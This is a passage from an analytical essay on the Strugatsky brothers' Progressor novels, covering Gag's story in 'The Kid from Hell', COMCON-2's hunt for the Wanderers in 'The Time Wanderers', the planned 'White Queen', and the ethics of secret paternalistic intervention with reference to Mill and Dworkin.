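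Suffering also seems unable to settle who has the right to decide, because people who have suffered disagree. The degens have endured the headaches and manhunts for much longer than Maxim, and some of their leaders want to keep the towers. If suffering gave them the right to speak for everyone, they could have overruled him. Sikorski would have a claim too, since he lives in disguise among rulers who plot to destroy one another and has presumably been in danger for far longer than Maxim, who lectures him about the people's destiny.

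Šindelář also takes Maxim as proof that a strong will and a kind heart can often do more than the best training. In this novel they do more damage than training does. Whether they also do more good depends on how many people survive the next few years, and the book ends before anyone can know. Šindelář regards Maxim as a bright exception among the amateurs who wander onto other planets, so it would be unwise to expect others to turn out the same way.

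The danger Maxim faced and his decision to stay are good reasons to trust his motives. But his best reason for acting is that people under the signal could not choose for themselves, which would have been just as true if he had never been in danger.

### The enlightened ruler

A reader who sides with Sikorski can take the novel as a defence of enlightened authoritarianism, the view that a backward or damaged country needs a wise ruler to reform it from above before its people can safely govern themselves. Sikorski fits the part well because he is intelligent, incorruptible and selfless, and he worries about grain supplies when everyone around him is preoccupied with power. The problems on his list are all real, and Maxim cannot show otherwise.

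The weakness of this reading is that Sikorski doesn't rule the country. He is one of several Fathers, alongside men like Smarty. He either could not prevent the war with Honti or decided not to try. To keep his seat he has to tolerate much of what his colleagues do, including the broadcasts and the hunt for degens, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a secret reformer from an ordinary member of the regime. If he died, his influence would pass to a successor, for whom the towers would work equally well.

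Censorship particularly affected this side of the book. The censored editions changed the Unknown Fathers' name to the Fire-bearing Creators, which lost the suggestion of a government that treats its citizens as children. Taran takes the coup that brought these rulers to power as a hint at the October Revolution of 1917. After the coup, Gai's uncle, a distinguished palaeontologist, no longer has his old flat to himself, a situation many Soviet families would have recognized.

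The two Earthmen originally had Russian names, Maxim Rostislavsky and Pavel Grigorievich. The brothers had to make them foreigners, but kept the new names when a 1992 edition restored most of the original text. With the Russian names, Soviet readers would have seen one of their own help run a dictatorship for the good of its subjects, then shout at another for bringing it down.

Maxim's last promise to Sikorski is the book's clearest answer to the rebels who wanted to capture the towers. He admits he doesn't know what to do about most of the problems on the list, and says he will do what people who understand them tell him. But as long as he is alive, nobody on Saraksh will build another centre, "even with the best intentions". Sikorski, who had meant well in planning to use the old centre against the Island Empire, would have to find another way to stop it.

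## "The Kid from Hell": intervention seen by one of its subjects

Gag, the hero of "The Kid from Hell" (1974), is as devoted to his ruler as Gai Gaal was to the Unknown Fathers on Saraksh. Gai's devotion came from a transmitter and wore off once he was out of range. Gag learned his devotion from the army and a war that never ends, so a well-meaning outsider could not remove it by blowing up a control centre.

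Gag narrates much of this short novel himself. Earlier books gave the people Earth is helping only a few pages to answer back, as when Arata told Rumata to go home. Here the reader mostly follows the thoughts of one such person, who is frightened, proud and often wrong. Kozlov thinks the novel shows how the agents look to the people they are trying to help more vividly than any of the brothers' other Progressor stories.

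### A soldier from Giganda

Gag (Gack in the English translation) is a teenage cadet in the Fighting Cats, an elite unit of the Alai Duchy on the planet Giganda. The duchy is at war with a neighbouring Empire. The armies have tanks, automatic rifles and rocket launchers, so Giganda is roughly at the level of 20th-century Earth, despite the medieval-sounding titles. TV Tropes' *The Kid From Hell* calls the planet post-apocalyptic, which doesn't fit, because the ruins Gag remembers come from a war that two working states are still fighting.

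In the first chapter, Gag is nearly killed in a fight with Imperial tanks. The Progressor Kornei Yashmaa finds him and takes him to Earth, where doctors save his life. Gag then moves into Kornei's house, where a robot serves him.

Summaries of the book disagree about why Gag is on Earth. According to TV Tropes, Earth is testing how well a "savage" would adjust to utopia. Kozlov writes that the Earthmen abduct Gag and settle him with Kornei so that he can learn to live in their world. But Gag reports that Kornei keeps telling him to study, read and look around, because in three or four months Gag will go home and start building a new life. If Kornei means this, Earth is giving Gag a long convalescence with some schooling and does not intend to keep him permanently.

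"Abduct" also seems too harsh a word for the rescue itself. A dying boy cannot say whether he wants to be treated on another planet, but most people in his position would want to live, so while he is unconscious it is reasonable to assume he would agree. That assumption becomes harder to justify as he recovers, because somebody can then ask him.

### Shepherds and bulls

Gag first takes Earth for a psychological exercise that the Alai army has devised for its future officers. When Kornei proves that they are on a different planet, Gag decides that his superiors must have sent him there on a mission too secret to explain. Both theories are absurd, but they let him believe that his own side controls what is happening to him.

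The next theory is darker. He can see how powerful his hosts are, and he thinks they walk around Giganda as if they owned it and know everything about its people, who have never heard of them. In the basement he finds a museum Kornei has set up with animals from other planets. These creatures lived a thousand light years away, he thinks, until somebody put them in a sack and brought them here for science. He imagines his hosts watching Giganda fight its wars and getting the sack ready. He asks what difference it makes to those in the sack whether the purpose is science or something else.

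The purpose matters a great deal, because a patient and a museum specimen have very different prospects. But Gag cannot observe it, and Kornei was tactless to house him above the collection.

Gag concludes that people on Earth must want slaves, because somebody has to do the work that keeps them comfortable. His robot does whatever he tells it, and machines like it are the reason his hosts don't need slaves. But he has never lived in a place where labour cost nothing, and it isn't obvious that a robot could replace a whole class of people.

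Gag then asks Kornei about the war. Kornei tells him frankly that Earth has intervened and will end the fighting within three or four months. When Gag asks who will win, Kornei says nobody will; there will just be peace. Gag thinks Kornei has given away Earth's real motive, which is to avoid wasting the material, just as shepherds don't let their bulls fight and cripple each other.

The comparison is good, even though the conclusion is false. A shepherd who plans to sell the herd would separate two fighting bulls, and so would a passer-by who hates to see animals suffer. Gag can't work out which of these Earth is from anything he sees in Kornei's house. Good food and patient conversation take his hosts almost no effort, so a slaver with their resources could easily provide them. Gag expects the worst because of his upbringing, but a more trusting guest would have no better evidence for a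 more comfortable guess.

Kornei is also far more open than Rumata was with Arata, or Sikorski with Maxim. When Gag asks him directly about a secret operation against Gag's country, he answers. His frankness doesn't earn him Gag's trust, because Gag cannot check what Kornei tells him, warn anyone at home or change the plan.

### The end of the war

About a month into his stay, Gag learns that the Progressors have stopped the war. The Alai Duchy and the Empire no longer exist.

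The novel gives few details of how Earth did this. Kozlov can only infer that Earth planted agents everywhere. The vagueness suits Gag's point of view, since he is in no position to find out how a few foreigners brought down two governments.

Measured in lives saved, the news is good, because boys like Gag were dying in large numbers for a duke and now they will stop. It is probably the greatest success that any of the novels up to this point credits to Earth's agents. Dziuba reports the critic Mark Amusin's view that the brothers' work turned pessimistic in the 1970s and retreated into questions of morality. This book is pessimistic even though the plan succeeds. The agents get the peace they wanted, and one of its beneficiaries is so horrified that he demands to go home at once.

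Part of his horror comes from a common mistake about war. His comrades died for a victory, so a draw seems to make their deaths pointless, but more deaths would not have given theirs a point. If nothing else troubled him, Kornei could reasonably hope that the boy would get over it.

But Gag has other grievances that are harder to answer. Kornei had forecast a peace without a winner, but did not mention that Gag's country would disappear. Either Kornei knew and kept it from him, or the planners did not foresee it. And if a peace party in Alai had ended the war, it would have had to win over people like Gag, or at least defeat them in public. He might have hated the result, but he would have known whom to blame and could have tried to reverse it. Instead, people whose existence his countrymen do not suspect made the decisions about his country while he was a guest of one of them.

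Kozlov says that Gag feels like a prisoner in the new world and a traitor to his own. It is easy to see why he feels like a traitor, even though he has done nothing against Alai. While it fell, he was safe and well fed in the house of a man who helped bring it down.

Plague and turmoil follow the peace on Giganda. The book gives no reason to think that Earth caused the plague, and epidemics often follow wars, but a country that has just lost its government is badly placed to fight one. Earth's doctors can save a boy who was as good as dead, so they could presumably do a lot about an epidemic, but the last chapter shows only local doctors fighting it. Earth had already been willing to abolish two states in secret, so it seems strange that it would then hold back on medicine, if caution was the reason.

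### The duke's tobacco

Gag never settles in at Kornei's house, where he has everything he could ask for except something to do. He wears his uniform, drills the robot until it behaves like a recruit, and has it build fortifications. This is funny but also rather sad, because the robot is the only thing on Earth he outranks. On Giganda, a person's place depends on his branch of the army and his unit, and Gag had reached one of the best units at an early age.

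In his worst moments Gag comforts himself with the happiest memory of his life. It is a clear, frosty day after a battle, and columns of smoke rise into a green sky. The snow on the square is grey with soot, and frozen corpses lie about. The duke, in soft red boots and leaning on an adjutant's arm, walks along the line of surviving cadets and stops in front of Gag. His face is yellow and deeply lined, not smooth as in the portraits. He puts a hand on Gag's shoulder, tells the "kitten" to open his mouth, and pops in a cube of his own chewing tobacco, mixed with lime and dried mustard.

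Kozlov compares the scene to newsreels of Hitler inspecting the Hitler Youth, and the tobacco to communion bread, which the believer receives in his mouth like a child. Both comparisons fit. The duke is moved almost to tears by the "faithful invincible" youngsters he is getting killed.

The scene also shows why Kornei has trouble winning Gag over. Earth saved Gag's life and the duke only gave him a lump of bad tobacco, but the duke made him feel that he mattered. Kornei's method is to tell Gag the truth about such men, and Gag complains that Kornei has managed to befoul every great man his people pray to. Kornei is very likely right about the facts. But a captured soldier would expect an enemy propagandist to say the same things, and Gag hears them from the man who decides when he may leave.

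Gag discovers by accident that other people from Giganda live on Earth. They have adapted, and they want nothing to do with him. Their success shows that Earth can resettle people from his planet, so his failure must have something to do with who he was on Giganda. When he meets one of them, the two cannot relate to each other, and Gag beats him up without knowing why.

Afterwards he thinks the only thing left for him is a bullet in the forehead. He says they have broken his spine and turned the whole world upside down. He no longer knows how to live, what to live for, or how to look Kornei in the eye.

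Kozlov sees the beginnings of mercy in this remorse, and thinks mercy is so foreign to everything Gag believed that it could destroy his whole system of beliefs. He connects this with the brothers' own generation, who had sincerely loved Stalin and then learned what he had done. The parallel is convincing as far as the pain goes, but Soviet readers heard the truth about Stalin at home, from the leaders of their own party, among millions of others going through the same thing. Gag has to go through it alone, as a guest of the people telling him.

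### A rifle made on Earth

When Kornei refuses to send him back, Gag gets the robot to help him make an automatic rifle and ammunition. He threatens to shoot Kornei unless Kornei sends him home. Kornei could easily disarm him but lets him go.

There were serious reasons to refuse. Gag is very young, has just been thinking about suicide, and wants to go to a place where plague is spreading and nobody is in charge. He is also a trained killer with a grudge who could do a lot of harm there. TV Tropes notes that he has no qualms about torturing and executing prisoners, and that some critics called him a fascist. The danger to others seems the strongest reason to keep him, because it doesn't depend on knowing better than Gag what is good for him.

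Gag's wish to go home is a product of his upbringing, but this is a weaker reason to disregard it, because Kornei's preference for Earth is also a product of upbringing, and Earth's Teachers shape children just as deliberately. If an upbringing in Alai were enough to discount a person's wishes, Earth could ignore the wishes of everybody on Giganda, including those who are grateful for the peace. Earth would have to show that Gag's wish depends on a particular false belief. He does wrongly suspect that Earth wants slaves, but he would probably still want to go home without that suspicion, because he also misses his own people and has nothing to do on Earth.

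Gag's despair isn't clearly a reason to keep him on Earth either. One should normally be slow to let a suicidal person walk into danger, but Earth, where he is safe, is also what makes him want to die, and another month there might make his despair worse. Kornei could have tried to find him useful work there first, but Gag's talents are for soldiering, and Earth has no soldiers.

Kornei had also promised Gag that he would go home in a few months, when the war was over, and it is now over. Even ordinary armies are supposed to release their prisoners when the fighting stops, even if the prisoners' towns are unpleasant places to return to.

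A person's wish to go back to a worse place is a reason to allow it, and a strong one when he has lived in both places and the main risk is to himself. Giganda is worse in the usual sense of being colder, hungrier and more dangerous, but it is also the only place where Gag knows what to do. The reason would be much weaker if he believed that the duke still ruled and was waiting for him, but he knows by the time he picks up the rifle that the duchy is gone.

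Gag's threat doesn't strengthen his case, since a person can be ready to kill for a very bad idea. It may have shown Kornei how much Gag wanted to leave, but that is an ugly way to find out, and Kornei could have learned the same thing by taking Gag's first request seriously. When Kornei refused that request, Gag had nobody else to appeal to, as far as he could tell.

His release puts Earth's secret at some risk, because he knows who ended the war. The risk is probably small, since few people would believe such a story from a discharged cadet, just as few believed Maxim on Saraksh.

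The release is also the best evidence about Earth that Gag ever receives. A slaver might treat a slave generously but would have no reason to let him go. Kozlov says that Gag never comes to believe in his rescuers' good intentions. If so, he overlooks the one thing they did that does not easily fit his theory.

### Home

In the last chapter, Gag is back on Giganda, helping local doctors who are fighting the plague in a nearby city. He feels that he is home.

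Kozlov reads Gag's quick return to Giganda as a retreat. In his view, it is the only way Gag can find to keep himself intact, because Giganda is his own world, however monstrous, and nothing there will challenge how he sees things any more.

This underrates how much of that world has gone. The duke no longer rules, the Fighting Cats have no state to serve, and the enemy Gag grew up hating has no empire. If he wanted to protect his old beliefs, he would have done better to stay in Kornei's house, where he could drill his robot and think of Alai as it used to be, because in the ruins he will see evidence against those beliefs every day.

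It is harder to say whether he has changed. His happiest memory involved a square full of corpses, yet he is now trying to keep strangers alive without being ordered to. His shame after the beating suggests that something had begun to shift before he left. But helping in an epidemic calls for much the same qualities as the Fighting Cats did. It is urgent and dangerous, requires discipline, and gives him comrades. He may be the same person, doing something better with the same qualities. If the first people he met had been Alai officers planning to restore the duke, he might have felt at home with them too.

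Either way, Gag is more useful to Giganda than he was to anybody on Earth. The Progressors wanted people on Giganda who would rebuild it after the war, and Kornei had urged Gag to stay on Earth and study so that he could become one of them. Gag threatens to shoot Kornei instead, and starts the rebuilding work without finishing his studies.

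## "The Time Wanderers" and the unwritten sequel: Earth as the civilization being steered

In "The Time Wanderers" (1985–86), the last novel the brothers completed about this future, security officers on Earth have begun to wonder whether somebody has a trap ready for them, much as Gag thought his hosts on Earth were preparing one for his planet.

COMCON-2 suspects the Wanderers of doing to Earth what Earth's Progressors do to other planets. Its officers can't easily call the idea far-fetched, because their own civilization approves of such work and some of them used to do it. Few of them are comfortable imagining it being done to them.

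### What the Wanderers left behind

Nobody in the cycle meets a Wanderer. People know of them from the objects they left behind, such as the highway on Saula, and from what they seem to have done on other planets.

The most disturbing case is the planet Hope in "Beetle in the Anthill", where an environmental disaster had caused a disease that made people grow old and die in their teens. The Wanderers apparently took nearly the whole population away, and they seem to have lured the remaining children with bright toys. Anyone who knows about the disease will probably call this a rescue, but the few inhabitants still hiding in the ruins are terrified of it because they know only that people go away and never come back.

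In the same novel Sikorski, by then the head of COMCON-2, shoots the Progressor Lev Abalkin. Abalkin grew from an embryo left by the Wanderers, and Sikorski fears he might be carrying out a program they hid in him. Kornei Yashmaa, who took Gag in, came from the same set of embryos. About twenty years later, when "The Time Wanderers" takes place, Sikorski is dead and most people find his fears faintly ridiculous. An officer who still shares them risks being told he has "Sikorski syndrome".

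### Bromberg's memorandum

Maxim Kammerer now runs COMCON-2's Department of Unusual Events. He sends his data to Isaac Bromberg, whom Kirkus Reviews calls a "brilliant but erratic" researcher, and Bromberg replies with a list of events that might reveal the Wanderers' purpose. It is surprising that COMCON-2 consults Bromberg, because he spent decades fighting Sikorski over the service's habit of keeping dangerous knowledge secret.

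Bromberg's memorandum starts with a theory about where intelligence is heading. Every intelligent species begins in poverty, suspicion and spite. If all goes well, it reaches the greatest unity that still lets people remain individuals, which is roughly where Earth is now. After that, a species can either stop, turn in on itself and lose interest in the physical world, or take charge of its own evolution, with separate minds joining in a single whole that he calls the Monocosm.

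Bromberg supposes that the Wanderers have taken the second course and are looking for others who could join them. Most humans would probably be unsuitable, so he expects a small part of humanity to overtake the rest quickly and permanently, through the will and skill of a civilization quite alien to humans.

He works out from this purpose what people on Earth might notice. The Wanderers would have to search for, select and prepare suitable individuals, and they could hardly do so without causing events that a careful observer would see. He tells Kammerer to watch for mass phobias, new messianic teachings, unexplained disappearances, and people who suddenly acquire unusual talents. He also recommends watching herd animals and the golovans living on Earth, who may sense something alien before humans do.

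This is a sensible way to look for a secret helper, because an agent who hides his name and his reasons still cannot hide everything his job requires. Rumata's job in Arkanar was to find gifted people and get them out of the country, so gifted people disappeared, which a clever official could have predicted without having heard of Earth.

But if that official had counted missing scholars, he would have been badly misled. Most of Arkanar's missing scholars had been taken by the grey companies or Reba's torturers, and he could not have told which ones Rumata had rescued. Bromberg's list has the same weakness. Earth has billions of people, and every year some of them will develop a strange fear, follow a prophet, or discover in middle age that they can compose music. The memorandum contains no estimate of how often such things would happen on an Earth that nobody was steering.

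Publishers Weekly's review of the English translation of *The Time Wanderers* mentions a rapid increase in unexplained events, including monster sightings and ordinary people turning into geniuses. An increase is better evidence than a total only if somebody was counting just as carefully before the worry began. A department set up to collect reports of unusual events will tend to receive more each year, as it hires staff and people learn where to send them.

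It is harder to explain the monsters by better record-keeping. In one of the novel's main episodes, repulsive creatures crawl through a small northern holiday village at night, and most of the residents flee. A few are not frightened and even feel sorry for the creatures. The episode fits Bromberg's theory rather well, since a frightening event that sorts people by their reactions could be a test.

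### Finding traces and finding none

Skillful covert steering leaves few traces, so COMCON-2 cannot rule out interference by the Wanderers just because it finds no evidence. Some invented numbers help illustrate how little a search can achieve.

Imagine a thousand planets like Earth, with secret helpers at work on a hundred of them. The helpers are skilled, so they leave something suspicious on only twenty of those hundred. Coincidence produces something equally suspicious on ninety of the other nine hundred. An officer who knows this, and nothing else about his own planet, should start by assuming a 10% chance that it has helpers.

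If he finds a suspicious event, his planet is one of 110, of which twenty have helpers, so his suspicion should rise from 10% to about 18%. If he finds nothing after years of work, it is one of 890, of which eighty have helpers, so his suspicion should fall only to about 9%. If the helpers were skilled enough to leave traces on only ten of their hundred planets, suspicious events would be as common on free planets as on steered ones, and he would learn nothing from the search.

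He would be making a mistake, though, if he became more suspicious both when he found a trace and when he found none. If a trace makes steering more likely, its absence must make steering at least slightly less likely. This is easy to forget when every failure to find a trace can be explained by the Wanderers being very good at their work. Šindelář's complaint about the Progressors' theory of history, that it explains every surprise afterwards, applies equally to this fear.

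The fear is also hard to give up because so much is at stake. An officer who sees only a 9% chance of a threat to all humanity may still feel that he can't ignore it. Sikorski reasoned this way about Abalkin and killed him without ever finding out whether the program existed.

Some kinds of evidence are far better than those on Bromberg's list. Don Reba found Rumata out partly through his gold, which was impossibly pure. Poets often go missing in a tyranny, so a thousand disappearances would have been weaker evidence than a single one of Rumata's coins. Reba had excellent evidence that somebody was there but almost none about who it was, and he blamed a demonic power.

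### Toivo Glumov and the good that is always good

The most determined hunter of Wanderers in Kammerer's department is Toivo Glumov, the son of Maya Glumova, who wept over what Earth had done to Abalkin. Toivo worked as a Progressor before he joined COMCON-2. His wife, Asya, thinks the job has warped him and speaks of a "professional deformation", a phrase quoted in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)* (Tereshchenko, 2024), a dissertation on encounters with the incomprehensible.

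Toivo tells Asya that nobody he works with expects the Wanderers to do harm. His colleagues are afraid that the Wanderers will start doing good on Earth, as the Wanderers understand it. Asya answers that good is always good.

He replies from his own experience. He says he was a Progressor for only three years and brought people nothing but good, and they hated him for it. He thinks they were within their rights, because the gods had barged in uninvited, without asking permission, and begun to do good, the kind that is always good. The gods acted secretly because they knew in advance that mortals would not understand their aims, or would not accept them if they did.

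Then he applies this to Earth. He has no idea what the Wanderers might be offering, but he knows they would have come uninvited and in secret. He concludes that they think they know better than humans what humans need, and expect humans to misunderstand or reject the plan. He doesn't want that and refuses to discuss it further. He jokes about his own Sikorski syndrome and asks Asya to be kind to him.

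Part of the speech is puzzling. If Toivo worked in secret, the people who hated him did not know that he was a god who had come uninvited. They must have hated the local man he pretended to be, perhaps for interfering in their business or for not explaining his reasons. So their hatred doesn't show that they objected to being steered. Toivo means that they would have been entitled to hate him if they had known everything, and his argument would be equally good if they had liked him.

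The speech also treats two different reasons for secrecy as one. A helper may keep quiet because people would not understand. Rumata had this problem with Arata, who took the Sun for the home of gods, and a patient teacher might have overcome it. A helper may also keep quiet to avoid a refusal, having guessed that people would understand and say no. Toivo's anger is much more justified in the second case, and he doesn't know which he would face on Earth.

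Toivo accepts for the sake of argument that the gods' good really is good. His objection goes further than that of Šindelář, who concludes that influencing a society's natural development too often causes more harm than good. Better planning could in principle reduce that harm, but Toivo would object even to a perfectly successful plan. This makes his objection harder to answer, but also harder to accept in every case, because it would seem to cover secretly curing a sick child as well as secretly redesigning a kingdom. The child's parents might well forgive an uninvited doctor, but Toivo never says whether he would.

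Toivo's methods fit badly with his principles. Late in the novel he tells Gennady Komov, a veteran specialist in contact with other civilizations, that they will have to give up some of the achievements of higher humanism, because they are dealing with Progressors and must act like Progressors. Toivo proposes everything from planting agents to forced mentoscopy, which is reading a person's mind on a screen against their will.

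Tereshchenko takes this as a sign that Toivo is still loyal to the principles of the Progressors. He certainly keeps their habits, though he has rejected their purpose with disgust. A government can use undercover agents against a secret enemy, as the police do every day, and still have some right to complain about secrecy. But the people whose minds Toivo wants to read would be citizens of Earth, most of them innocent, and nobody has asked them whether they want this protection. He would be doing them good in secret because he knows what they need and expects them to refuse.

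### Gorbovsky's doubt

Leonid Gorbovsky, the old spaceman, is near death when Kammerer and Komov bring him the problem. He doesn't believe the Wanderers are acting as Progressors.

He thinks humans do such work because they are mourning Earth's own past, much as people try to stop a younger brother from repeating their mistakes. He doubts that a truly advanced civilization would bother, because humans would be more like ants to it, and their troubles would not remind it of anything.

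Gorbovsky is kinder to the Progressors than Toivo is, but both accounts can be true, because Gorbovsky explains why the Progressors help and Toivo describes what it is like to be helped. A man who discovers that strangers have been managing his life may be touched to hear that they did it out of grief, but he would still be right to ask why nobody told him. The Progressors also act partly for themselves. If they are trying to relieve pain from their own history, they may choose remedies that suit that history better than the society they want to help, much as Rumata kept looking for the German 1930s in a country threatened by monks.

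Gorbovsky's argument is weaker than it sounds as a prediction about the Wanderers, because it assumes that the only reason to steer others is one that humans would feel. Bromberg had already suggested that the Wanderers might be looking for new members, which they could do without any sympathy for humanity's past. The evacuation of Hope also suggests that they sometimes take trouble over less advanced people, whatever their reasons. Gorbovsky would have to say that Hope was a special case, or that someone else evacuated it.

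If he is right that only a fairly young civilization wants to be a Progressor, Earth may outgrow its missions to other planets. The people of Arkanar and Giganda might then lose their helpers in the middle of the work, when the helpers become too advanced to care.

### People from Earth

The people behind the unusual events turn out to be from Earth. They are the Ludens, a secret society of humans whose rare latent powers have taken them beyond humanity, and they have been testing the population to find others like themselves. Toivo learns that he has the same powers. Although the idea of joining the Ludens horrifies him, he does so, and he soon stops visiting the people he loved.

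So Gorbovsky was right to doubt that the Wanderers were responsible, but Bromberg was right about nearly everything else. Somebody was searching for suitable people, selecting them and preparing them, and a small group was leaving the rest of humanity behind. Bromberg misidentified who was doing it because he had deduced his list of signs from the purpose he imagined the Wanderers had, and the Ludens had much the same purpose. He could not have worked out from the phobias and monsters which of the two was responsible. COMCON-2 had better equipment than Reba but made the same mistake.

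Tereshchenko points out that the threat everybody assumed was outside their civilization was inside it all along. COMCON-2 uncovered a real secret by following a false theory, so its suspicions were not simply paranoia. But because the agency expected aliens, it had little reason to look closely at respected colleagues, and the Ludens benefited from that for years.

### "The White Queen"

The brothers planned another novel about Kammerer, "The White Queen" (also "The White Ferz", after the Russian word for the queen in chess). Arkady died in 1991, before they had written it, and Boris decided not to write it alone. He described the plan later in the 1990s, in a foreword to an anthology in which younger writers continued the brothers' stories.

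In the new novel, Kammerer was to make his way into the interior of the Island Empire on Saraksh. "The Inhabited Island" shows only the Empire's murderous submarine crews. According to Boris, somebody had designed the Empire with the ruthless logic of a creator who has given up on getting rid of evil and decided to put it somewhere instead.

The Empire consists of three circles. Its sadists, born killers and thugs live in the outer one, where nobody punishes them and force is the only law. They also defend the country and carry out its attacks. Ordinary people, neither angels nor devils, live in the middle circle. At the centre is a warm, safe and free world, which Boris compared to the brothers' Noon Universe, where talented and friendly people live by the highest moral standards. Society moves everyone born in the Empire into the circle that suits their gifts, temperament and morals, gently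 if possible and roughly if necessary.

This would have been embarrassing for Earth's experts. Sikorski had seen the Empire simply as an invader to be stopped, and Abalkin's posts there as an agent were all on its violent side. Going by the plan, Earth had judged the whole country by the people it had thrown out. The discovery would not excuse the massacres, since the decent people at the centre are safe partly because the killers on the edge are busy killing foreigners, who had no say in the arrangement.

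In the scene that was to end the book, Kammerer talks to an inhabitant of the inner circle. Appalled by the system, he explains that Earth does things differently and describes its theory of education, its Teachers, and their patient work with every child. The man listens politely, then says that the theory is elegant but nobody could carry it out in practice. He tells Kammerer that such a world can't be built, only invented. He is afraid that Kammerer lives in a world that someone invented, before him and without him, and that Kammerer has never guessed.

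The Progressors' case depends on the point the man has raised. They have always been able to answer doubts about their goal by pointing to Earth, where ordinary human beings live without cruelty or want. If Earth's success is impossible without hidden help, it no longer shows that Arkanar or Giganda could get there too. The Strugatskys themselves wrote, in a passage that Tereshchenko quotes, that the Noon world will be possible only if humanity develops a "High theory of education" and puts it into practice. Otherwise, they wrote, each generation will repeat the one before.

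The remark has a second meaning, since two writers in Moscow and Leningrad did invent Kammerer's world. Boris said that the line was meant to close the whole cycle, and he wondered whether it was an epitaph for the brothers' view of the world or a verdict on it. He was writing after Arkady's death and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which may partly explain the gloom. In 1994 he remarked that humanity has invented nothing more attractive than communism. One can agree with him and still suspect that such a society can exist only as an invention.

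Within the story, the inhabitant's opinion isn't strong evidence, because he has never seen Earth and has a motive to believe that a kind society needs somewhere to send its brutes. He lives comfortably in a country that sends them to its outer circle, which would be an unnecessary crime if Earth's methods worked.

But Kammerer is badly placed to refute him. He grew up on Earth, learned its history in school, and spent years in a service that looked for secret influence there and first blamed the wrong people. If some earlier power had secretly made Earth turn out well, he would expect to have the same happy memories and the same confidence in the Teachers. He could offer to show the man Earth, but Kornei Yashmaa tried that with Gag, who lived there in comfort and decided that his hosts must want slaves.

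## What the cases share: the argument for secret help and the objections to it

Nobody in the cycle sets out the whole case for the Progressors in one place. Kornei defends the peace on Giganda, Kondor defends patience, and Sikorski lists the disasters he had hoped to prevent. But their work makes sense only if they believe roughly the following:

1. They know what is good for the other society.
2. They can predict what will happen if they act.
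3. Power over that society will not corrupt them.
4. If they asked the people, the people would refuse or misunderstand, so they have to act in secret.
5. The suffering they prevent matters more than the self-rule they take away.

The argument needs all five. A planner who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

| Case | Who acts | How secretly | With what knowledge | At whose risk | Result |
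| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saula | Three amateurs | Openly | Almost none | Their own and the prisoners' | They free nobody |
| Arkanar | The Institute's observers | In disguise | Years of experience and a mistaken theory | The scholars', Kira's and their own | They save some scholars, but the Holy Order takes the country |
| Saraksh | Sikorski | In disguise, even from Maxim | Detailed | The whole population's | Maxim wrecks the plan before anyone can judge it |
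| Saraksh | Maxim | He hides the attack from the rulers | He understands the towers but not the coming famine | The population's and his own | The signal stops, and the rest is unknown |
| Giganda | Progressors | Hidden from nearly everyone | Enough to end a war | Both populations' | Peace, two states abolished, then plague |
| Panta | Earth's planners | They mean to move everyone unnoticed | They know about the star but not who lives on Ark | The people of Panta and whoever lives on Ark | They give up Ark |
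| Hope | The Wanderers, apparently | Completely | Unknown | The inhabitants' | Nearly everyone disappears |

The brothers picked these cases because they were difficult, so the number of failures is poor evidence of how often such help would fail in reality. The table is more useful for seeing who bears the risk. The people who receive the help always bear much of it, while the helpers can usually go home if things go wrong.

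### Paternalism and Mill's exception

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says a helper acts paternalistically when he interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because he believes it will make the person better off. Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's wishes, because it includes interfering with people who, like nearly everybody on Giganda, don't know about the interference and so can neither agree nor refuse.

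Some of what Earth's agents do falls outside this definition. A scholar who wants Rumata to get him across the border has consented. Locking up Don Reba would restrict his liberty to protect the people he would otherwise kill, so it would not be paternalistic. Gag's case is mixed. Šindelář thinks Earth healed and educated Gag to influence his society through him, which would make Gag's own good only one of the reasons.

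The best-known rule against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may compel a member of a civilised community only to stop him from harming other people. His own good is "not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason or plead with him, but they may not force him.

In the next paragraph Mill exempts children from the rule, along with "backward states of society", which he compares to childhood. He considers despotism a legitimate way to govern barbarians if the despot aims to improve them and succeeds. Until people can improve through free and equal discussion, Mill thinks the best they can hope for is an Akbar or a Charlemagne to obey. He had recently retired after 35 years with the East India Company when he published this.

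Mill allows the improving ruler "any expedients", which presumably includes a Progressor's disguise, although Akbar and Charlemagne ruled openly and their subjects knew who was responsible. But the permission depends on success, so an agent cannot be sure he has it when he acts. The comparison with childhood also fits Arkanar badly, because its people are not all at one stage of growth. They include both Budach and the boys taking their examination in torture. Budach is capable of free and equal discussion, and the main obstacle to it is that the government burns people like him.

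Mill is much stricter in a later chapter, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Mill's "Harm Principle"*. A writer had proposed a "civilizade" against the Mormons, whose polygamy Mill also considered a step backwards. Mill replies that he is not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilized, as long as the other community attacks nobody and lets dissatisfied members leave. He adds that outsiders should stay out if the victims of a bad law have not asked for help.

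Arkanar fails these conditions, because the greys hang fugitives along the roads and Arata asks for help whenever he sees Rumata. So even Mill's stricter position leaves some room for intervention there. It does so on better grounds than his exception, because it considers what the victims want rather than how backward they are.

### 1. They know what is good for the other society

The planned evacuation of Panta supports this premise best, since people obviously want to survive the death of their sun. Gag's case is the strongest evidence against it, because Earth gave him health, safety and good food, yet he threatened to shoot his host unless he could leave.

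The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks whether the person being helped is mistaken by a standard within his own outlook, including that of his ideal self, or only by somebody else's. On Panta the helpers can appeal to what the inhabitants already care about. Kornei can do this with Gag up to a point, since Gag would not want to admire a fraud and the duke very probably was one. But Gag also wants comrades, duties and a place among his own people, and it is hard to show that he is wrong to want them by any standard of his own.

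In *On Liberty*, Mill says that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and which they may easily misapply even when they are right. This objection applies to the basis theory, which is a general presumption about entire planets.

The best reply is that the Progressors only need to recognize a few evils, such as plague and torture, about which the victims nearly always agree with them. They don't need to know what a good life is. This seems right, but it justifies less than they have taken on. It would support sending doctors to Giganda and getting people out of the Merry Tower, but it wouldn't be a basis for choosing Giganda's political system once the fighting stopped.

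### 2. They can predict what will happen if they act

The Progressors can cite Giganda as evidence that they can predict events, because Kornei forecast that the war there would end within months and it did. The strongest evidence against them is the coup in Arkanar, which the Institute's historians failed to foresee even though an observer had warned them about Reba.

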